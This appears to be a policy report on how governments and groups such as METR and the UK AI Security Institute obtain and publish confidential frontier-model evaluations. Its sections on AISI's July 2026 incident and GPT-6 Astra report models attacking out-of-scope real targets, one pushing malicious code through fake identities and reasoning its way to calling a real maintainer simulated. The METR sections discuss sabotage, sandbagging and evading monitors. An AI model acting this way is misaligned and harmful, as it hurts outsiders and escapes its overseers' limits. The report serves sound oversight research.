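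If the agency showed the representative the full file by mistake and they passed it to a newspaper, prosecutors could not charge them under the Trade Secrets Act. The official who showed it to them might be at greater legal risk, because the act covers unauthorized disclosure to anyone. If the agency appointed the representative as an SGE, the act would apply to them too, but the developer would still have good reason to object to a rival's employee reading its filter settings.

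The criminal law on leaks by officials probably doesn't cover the contractor, even though the agency may trust this person most because they know the most about the test. Drug law partly fills this gap with a separate offence for anyone who reveals certain trade secrets submitted under it, but there is no equivalent for frontier models. The agency could solve the problem by appointing the contractor as a special government employee, if the work fits within 130 days and the conflict rules allow it.

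If the agency also followed the FDA's practice on publication, the public could get the 10 pages of results and perhaps the 20 on method, with a note that 70 pages were missing. The agency might also have to cut any parts of the method that named pathogens or techniques. If it had promised the developer secrecy for the whole file, a FOIA request might produce none of the 100 pages. The public could still read the committee's advice but could not check it against the results.

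### Federal advisory bodies on AI

It is unclear whether any federal advisory body on AI has received developers' confidential data on these terms. The two most obvious candidates were poorly suited to receive it. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in a 2020 law, gave the president general advice on matters such as research, jobs and competitiveness. Its members included James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, announced in 2024, included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Neither body needed unpublished test results to give that kind of advice, and a developer would be unlikely to share confidential data with a group that included its rivals.

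An official notice closing part of a meeting to discuss trade secrets would be good evidence that the committee had received some. But a committee may receive confidential information without such a notice, since members of FDA committees get confidential papers even for meetings that are entirely open. A committee could make clear what it had received by listing in its report the kinds of unpublished documents its members had read, usually without revealing their contents.

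## The classified American review of frontier models

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to build a classified test of how good frontier models are at hacking. His Executive Order 14409 appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Outside experts need a security clearance to see the test, and the government has not published the rules for its access to the models.

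### The order of 2 June

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies include the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so neither group has a right to see them.

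The NSA's director has the final say after consulting other officials, but the order is unclear about what the director decides. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold and then states that the director shall make "such a determination", which could mean the threshold alone. Commentators generally assume that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether each model crosses it, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* does.

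The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early mainly to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the government's testing could end well before the public release.

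Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump adviser David Sacks had secured the short window and the voluntary approach despite opposition from people who wanted mandatory testing. An earlier draft reportedly allowed a 90-day window. Sacks and another official also pushed for a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

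Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected there that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice developers keep some control, because the NSA cannot benchmark an unreleased model it does not have. A developer that declined would mostly risk having its model labelled after release.

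The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not help an adviser find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether a developer's staff would notice a misbehaving agent.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said the White House would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

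Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, and several companies went to Washington on 4 August to review it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that they agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

The framework is also supposed to set the confidentiality rules for the government's access. Without it, outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether an NSA contractor may read a model's chain of thought or whether testers who disagree with the official result may take their concerns to Congress.

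In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that the coalition thought secrecy would entrench the biggest companies. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

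### How an outside scientist gets a clearance

Scientists cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a contractor doing classified work for one, must decide that they need classified information for a particular job and sponsor them. For example, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the order that set up Trump's scientific advisory council, lets the council's co-chairs request clearances for members so that they can advise on classified matters.

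Information is classified at one of three levels: Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Access to material about intelligence sources and methods often requires separate approval on top of a clearance. Some of the NSA's benchmark could well require this approval, especially if it uses the agency's own hacking techniques.

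A scientist applying for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators check the answers, and for Top Secret they usually also interview people who know the applicant. This often takes months. An agency can grant temporary access while the investigation continues, but if it started looking for experts only when a developer offered a model for 30 days, it would probably be too late. It would need a pool of experts who already had clearances.

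Only US citizens can hold an ordinary security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project, but never more than the United States would share with that person's country. These restrictions matter a lot in AI because many leading researchers come from abroad, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian chair of the International AI Safety Report.

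People with a Top Secret clearance can read Top Secret information only if they also have a "need to know", which means that their task requires it. If the NSA asked an expert to check the scoring of its benchmark, the expert might therefore see the scores but not the tasks, and be unable to tell whether the tasks were any good.

The duties of secrecy last for life. The maximum prison sentence for disclosing national defence information is ten years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act for an official who leaks a company's secrets. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit writing on related subjects to the government before publishing it. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped this review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the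 case that the book contained no classified information.

A professor who studies AI and hacking might reasonably hesitate to accept these terms, because a few weeks of advising the NSA could mean submitting papers to a government reviewer for the rest of a career. The experts who publish most on the subject have the most to lose, and theirs is the advice the agency would most want.

### Clearances and company secrets

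A security clearance does not entitle a scientist to see a developer's trade secrets. The government can normally classify only information it owns, produces or controls, which does not include the test results in a company's own files. To read those results, the scientist needs the developer's permission or must work for an agency that already has the files and is allowed to share them.

A non-disclosure agreement with a developer also does not give outside advisers the right to see classified results. METR's staff saw confidential material at Anthropic, but that access would not entitle them to see how Anthropic's models scored on the NSA's benchmark.

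| | Who must agree before an adviser sees it? | Who must agree before the adviser publishes it? |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's tasks and threshold | The government | The government |
| Unpublished tests in the developer's files | The developer | The developer |
| An NSA report that draws on the developer's secrets | The government, and the developer if its terms of access restrict sharing | Both |

An adviser who wanted to explain why the NSA and a developer disagreed about a model would probably need the report in the last row. Either side could then block publication of the explanation, even if the other wanted it published.

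The developer could also be in an awkward position. It would usually be free to publish its own hacking tests, but if the NSA told it in confidence that the model had done much better on the classified benchmark, it could not publish that score.

### Why experts would want to see the threshold

Suppose the benchmark has 50 simulated attacks and a model is covered if it completes at least 30. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each attack on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per attack, it would complete about five and fall far short. With ten attempts, its chance of completing a given attack at least once is

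1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

so it would complete about 33 of the 50 and probably be covered. The model and the threshold are the same in both cases. Ten attempts may be the more realistic test, because a criminal who fails can usually try again, but a bank's defences might detect a noisy attacker after the first.

Cybersecurity experts could usefully debate this if they knew how many attempts the NSA allowed. Without a clearance, they can describe a good test, but they can't say whether the government's test is one. They also can't find out whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

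A cleared adviser could check all of this and might conclude that the threshold was too high. If the agency agreed, it could correct the threshold without telling the public, and the advice would have been useful. But if the agency disagreed, the adviser could probably say little in public beyond "I have seen the evidence and I think the threshold is wrong". An official could reply that other experts had seen the same evidence and thought the threshold was right, and readers would have to choose between them on reputation.

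### The arguments for and against classification

The order does not explain why the benchmark must be secret, but some reasons are fairly obvious. A good hacking test uses realistic attacks, and some might rely on flaws that nobody has fixed, so publishing the tasks would help attackers. Developers could also train models on the published tasks, after which a high score would be weak evidence of skill. The NSA might not want to reveal which attacks it considers difficult, since other countries could use this to judge its own abilities. Even the scores alone could help foreign spies decide which company's model was most worth stealing.

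According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government's broader aim is to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. In a Lawfare article on a draft of the order, Frazier and a co-author explained that the government and trusted partners could use early access to a model to find flaws and patch them before the model is released. This could help even if the public never learned the results, since a utility company can use a patch without knowing the model's benchmark score.

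Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also pointed out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Outsiders cannot check whether the criteria are too narrow while they are secret.

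Other critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it "voluntary" in name only. The order's clause against mandatory licensing only partly addresses this concern, because it limits only how officials may read that part of the order. The government can still pressure developers in other ways. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban". After that, a developer might not feel free to refuse the NSA.

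The case for secrecy is strong for the test tasks but much weaker for other details of the review. The government could publish the kinds of attack it tests, the number of attempts and the success rate that makes a model covered, without revealing the tasks. Experts could then contest the threshold, though they would still have to trust the agency about the quality of the tasks. The case for withholding the framework is weaker still, because the order does not classify it and the official quoted by Axios gave no security reason for withholding it. The White House could redact any sensitive passages.

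### Research centres as independent assessors

Mingyan Liu proposed a compromise on 9 October in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu would therefore have the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts but are not government agencies. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE, a nonprofit.

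The centres already do classified work on cybersecurity and AI, so they have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services after an assessment.

Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's function. Applicants currently have no public criteria to meet. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

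Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. Time may be the bigger problem, since a centre that took ten days to assess each model would use up a third of the 30-day window. It could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark in advance and examining individual models only in close cases.

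The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. A centre that got most of its income from the Defense Department might be reluctant to criticise a benchmark run by the NSA, which is part of that department, although its staff would probably still catch honest mistakes. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new research centre for the Commerce Department. That centre could assess the NSA's work without depending on the Defense Department, but the government would have to build it first.

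Neither type of centre would let the public see the classified evidence. But the government could allow the assessor to publish a short statement on whether it had seen all the tasks and scores, whether it agreed with the threshold, and whether the agency had overruled it. Readers would learn much more from this than from an official's assurance that experts had been consulted.

### Whether officials stopped CAISI from publishing

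The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers, and it used to publish some of its findings. The published findings gave experts without security clearances some government evidence to work with.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that was based on unnamed sources. According to the Journal, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

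On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and another official in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". Both letters cite the Journal, so they show that members of Congress took the report seriously but are not independent evidence for it.

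The Associated Press gave firmer evidence that the centre had stopped publishing its research, stating it as fact in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which ABC News published on 8 November. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had by then renamed itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about it.

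At least one assessment still came out after June. In July, NIST posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which CAISI had produced with Britain's AI Security Institute and which Khanna's letter cites. The pause may not have covered Chinese models or joint work with Britain, or officials may have made an exception for this report.

It is well established that CAISI largely stopped publishing, and officials probably told it to. The evidence for that instruction still comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, and the government has not publicly confirmed it.

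### Outside experts and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it cannot by itself compel a developer to hand over evidence.

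Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. These groups could tell officials what worries them without seeing anything confidential. It is unclear whether the Force will also ask independent scientists to examine secret evidence.

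The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the body most likely to do so. The White House told the AP that Trump had commissioned a report from it on the risks of AI. The White House also mentioned the Force, but did not say whether the two would work together. The council has up to 24 members, most from outside the government, including industry. Agencies must give it the scientific and technical information its co-chairs request, as far as the law permits. Members with clearances could therefore ask for the NSA's benchmark results, but the council has no equivalent power over developers.

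The council's mandate ends on 23 January 2027 unless Trump extends it, which leaves little time to clear any members who still need it.

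## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

A government can hire outside experts into a permanent institute that developers agree to trust, instead of admitting them one task at a time. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI), at first called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, and CAISI is its American counterpart. AISI recruited partly from the companies it would test. In February 2024, it reported that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers. By late 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

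### Access by agreement

Unlike the European Commission, neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements. The American institute announced its first two agreements in August 2024, in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to major new models before and after release. AISI also works with both companies. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to run joint tests and to share research, staff and access to models.

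The announcements mostly describe the subjects of cooperation. Much less is public about how long an institute has access to each model, whether the developer can ask for cuts to a report, or what happens when the institute and the developer disagree.

AISI's own posts give a better idea of what developers have allowed.

| Published | Subject of the test | Access |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 | Joint tests with the American institute before release |
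| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A snapshot from before release, to look for misalignment |
| April and May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A test before release, then a newer checkpoint |
| July 2026 | Frontier companies' internal monitors | Permission to attack the monitors and find weaknesses |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A test before release, with cyber filters off |
| October 2026 | Eight Anthropic and OpenAI models | Full chain of thought, with cyber filters off |
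| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber safeguards off |

A single test before release can miss a lot. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models try to break into. AISI's first report was accurate for the version it had tested, but within weeks it understated what the model could do.

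AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how both models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range without their cyber safeguards. Both broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An ordinary customer probably could not have obtained this result. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team therefore warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it did not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on this range, so readers can't yet tell whether they are unusually dangerous. It expects to test other companies' models later.

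Access to closed models does not seem to have included the weights. AISI's accounts of these tests describe giving the models tasks and reading their reasoning, but not holding copies of the models. Nothing public suggests that CAISI has held copies either. A developer that hosts the model may be able to watch the tests, and AISI, unlike the European Commission, cannot order it to switch off its logs.

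### Vetting and duties of secrecy

Institute staff must keep confidential information secret because they are public employees, whatever the agreement with the developer says. CAISI's federal employees, like special government employees (SGEs), can be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act if they leak a company's secrets.

Britain has no equivalent crime that covers company secrets in general. The Civil Service Code forbids staff to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave, and a developer could sue for breach of confidence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 allows up to two years in prison but covers only certain subjects, including defence, intelligence and information whose disclosure is likely to lead to a crime. The Act might cover a leaked transcript that explained how to break into a bank, but it probably wouldn't cover a leaked description of a company's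 training methods.

British civil servants pass a basic check of their identity, employment history and criminal record, and more sensitive posts require national security vetting. Vetting is mainly meant to identify people who might be disloyal or open to pressure, and is much less useful for spotting a researcher who hopes to work for a developer next. Separate rules let departments make senior officials wait up to two years before taking certain jobs. The EU does not require such a wait for members of its scientific panel. An institute that recruits from DeepMind needs such rules because some of its staff will want to return to the industry.

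### What the institutes publish

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can ultimately overrule its decisions about publication. In May 2024 it published tests of five leading models under colour names, so nobody could compare the results with a developer's claims. By November 2024 it was naming the models.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it praised the model for "respecting task boundaries", as Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI had tested the model before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In simulations described that autumn, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared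 with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

This is probably the clearest case of an institute publicly contradicting a developer, although AISI did not accuse OpenAI of making a false statement. AISI also published a figure that weakened its finding. In 89% of runs, the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

AISI also withholds some evidence. In its work on the incident described below, it replaced names and technical details with placeholders, and it shared the full transcripts with Anthropic and METR but not with the public.

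AISI kept publishing after CAISI had largely stopped, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on both institutes' websites. Joint testing might therefore help findings reach the public when one government would rather not publish them, if the institutes' agreement allows either to publish alone.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. As a "trusted testing partner", it could switch off the developers' filters, and it gave the agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting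 harm.

The activity continued from 25 July until general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. A developer deciding whether to lend AISI an unfiltered model would have good reason to ask about the missing monitoring and the prompt error.

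AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. The usual roles were partly reversed, because AISI, the outsider, had run the test and Anthropic, the developer, wanted to study what had happened. When Anthropic reported in September on four incidents in other tests, it had not yet assessed AISI's transcripts. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group got redacted versions. AISI (2026) described Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams also discussed their findings while they worked.

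Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation for AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements into its summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation.

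With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. An examiner who only asked the model questions would have judged it much too favorably.

The researchers could also read the full chain of thought, and they called this crucial to understanding the incident. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. The bad arguments all supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning",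 reaching conclusions that would let it finish the task.

AISI suspected that training had rewarded this habit. It could examine in detail what the model did and wrote, but it could not test this idea because it lacked information about the training process. Anthropic is in a much better position to investigate it.

The accounts agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, which matches AISI's count of ten after excluding the single GPT-5.6 Sol run. AISI had an interest in stressing the model's behaviour, and Anthropic had an interest in stressing the design of the test. Anthropic's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasised the need to discuss how to evaluate agents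 safely. But by October Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). That judgement and AISI's admission about the prompt are especially credible because each went against the interest of the organisation that made it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues declined to attribute the improvement to training.

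AISI has asked METR for an independent review and is giving it the transcripts. This is sensible because AISI was investigating an incident it had helped to cause.

### What developers and ministers control

A permanent institute has a large advantage over a short visit or a two-year panel in measuring what models can do. AISI has tested models since early 2024, so its staff can run successive models on the same scenarios and notice a trend, as they did with OpenAI's. They also don't need a new contract and new vetting each time a company finishes a model.

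A developer can still decide not to take part. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The release came about a month after AISI's incident report, but the timing alone does not show that Anthropic was retaliating. AISI did get access later, and by late October it had tested Mythos 5.1 in 300 simulated runs, with the cyber filters off and the full chain of thought available. But it lost the chance to find a problem before release, when its advice could have done the most good.

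An institute that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason to avoid offending them. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that it will publish bad news, but weaker evidence that it publishes all of it, because outsiders can't see any findings it may have softened or dropped.

Ministers can also control which risks AISI studies. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's researchers could be expert and well vetted and still have no say in such decisions.

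Researchers at the British institute are civil servants and cannot speak publicly independently of the government. Even when civil servants give evidence to a parliamentary committee, they normally do so on behalf of their ministers. A researcher who thought the department had suppressed a finding could argue the case internally or use a whistleblowing procedure, but resigning would not free them to publish it, because the duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

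## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's agreements with developers set the limits on what its researchers can publish about what they learn inside those companies. The researchers are not civil servants, so no minister can stop them from publishing. METR's terms with Anthropic changed several times between October 2025 and November 2026, as the company showed METR more of its evidence.

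METR is funded by donations, and donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It accepts no compensation for its work, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), although developers have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge. Anthropic therefore can't cut METR's income, but it can stop sharing evidence with METR.

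| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What METR said about redactions | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full risk report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Review before publication; no changes | Justified on balance | Risk is low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full risk report, an internal critique, private answers | Redaction and a veto; one point reworded | All five reasonable, though part of one could be public | Risk is very low but not negligible |
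| May 2026, automated research | Risk report and some non-public material | – | None to judge | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence is inadequate |
| May 2026, Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Internal models, raw chains of thought, company information | Approval of non-public facts but not of the report | Noted only if highly relevant to the conclusions | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments |
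| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the August risk report | Redaction and a veto; neither used | None made to the review | Risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| 5 November 2026, research acceleration | Internal data, about 15 interviews, private risk report | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |

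### The pilot review

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

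METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked that conclusion. The team started on 20 August with the full report, the redacted version and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also shared sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour and the evidence it had used to decide that the model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

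METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of statements for the company to confirm or decline. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. METR could not publish the answers. To test them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This check is clever because an employee who doesn't know the official answer can't repeat it. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, but this is weak evidence because it had managed only one interview by the time it published.

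A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look good. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR's access to the checklist answers made the public report more accurate, even though the public never saw those answers.

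Something similar happened in August 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff then noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They noticed it while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had read any. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

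Anthropic's argument in the pilot relied partly on Opus 4 not being a dramatic jump from its predecessor. The company supported this claim with estimates of "effective compute", the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. METR received the estimates but could not directly check their accuracy.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR considered how much the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were true, whether the cuts balanced its interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and justified on balance. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment were the compute estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR, without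 disclosing the information itself.

Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be pursuing bad goals by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The published review listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original ones.

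### Objections settled in private

METR's next review covered the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and took about a month. Anthropic shared the report without its five redactions and answered more than two dozen questions, many of them in a joint Slack channel. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks several objections as reduced or resolved by this private correspondence.

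Readers can learn more from some such marks than from others. METR had objected that Anthropic gave too little information on whether its reinforcement learning tasks rewarded models for seeking power. After Anthropic told it more about an automated scan of the tasks and the human checks that followed, METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. METR also told readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those, so readers can partly judge whether the downgrade was right.

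In another case, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. A model might refuse less because of better training, or because it had learned what its testers wanted. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped its objection, but the review does not say what the cause was.

Private answers could also reduce METR's confidence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

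Some of METR's best criticism rested on public evidence. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the public system card, three of them had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

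METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The redacted passages had little influence on these conclusions. METR gave more weight to the publicly known fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but didn't. METR did reword one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR also published its reviews of both the February and March versions of Anthropic's report, and METR (2026) recommended that readers use the earlier review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. Comparing the two reviews shows that two significant and six minor objections disappeared after Anthropic's revisions.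 If METR had published only the later review, Anthropic's original argument would have looked stronger than it was.

### Evidence that Anthropic left out

In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. That speedup became the subject of METR's largest investigation six months later.

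This time there were no redactions for METR to judge. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic published only summaries of evidence it relied on heavily, namely internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and the staff survey. METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to publish only summaries.

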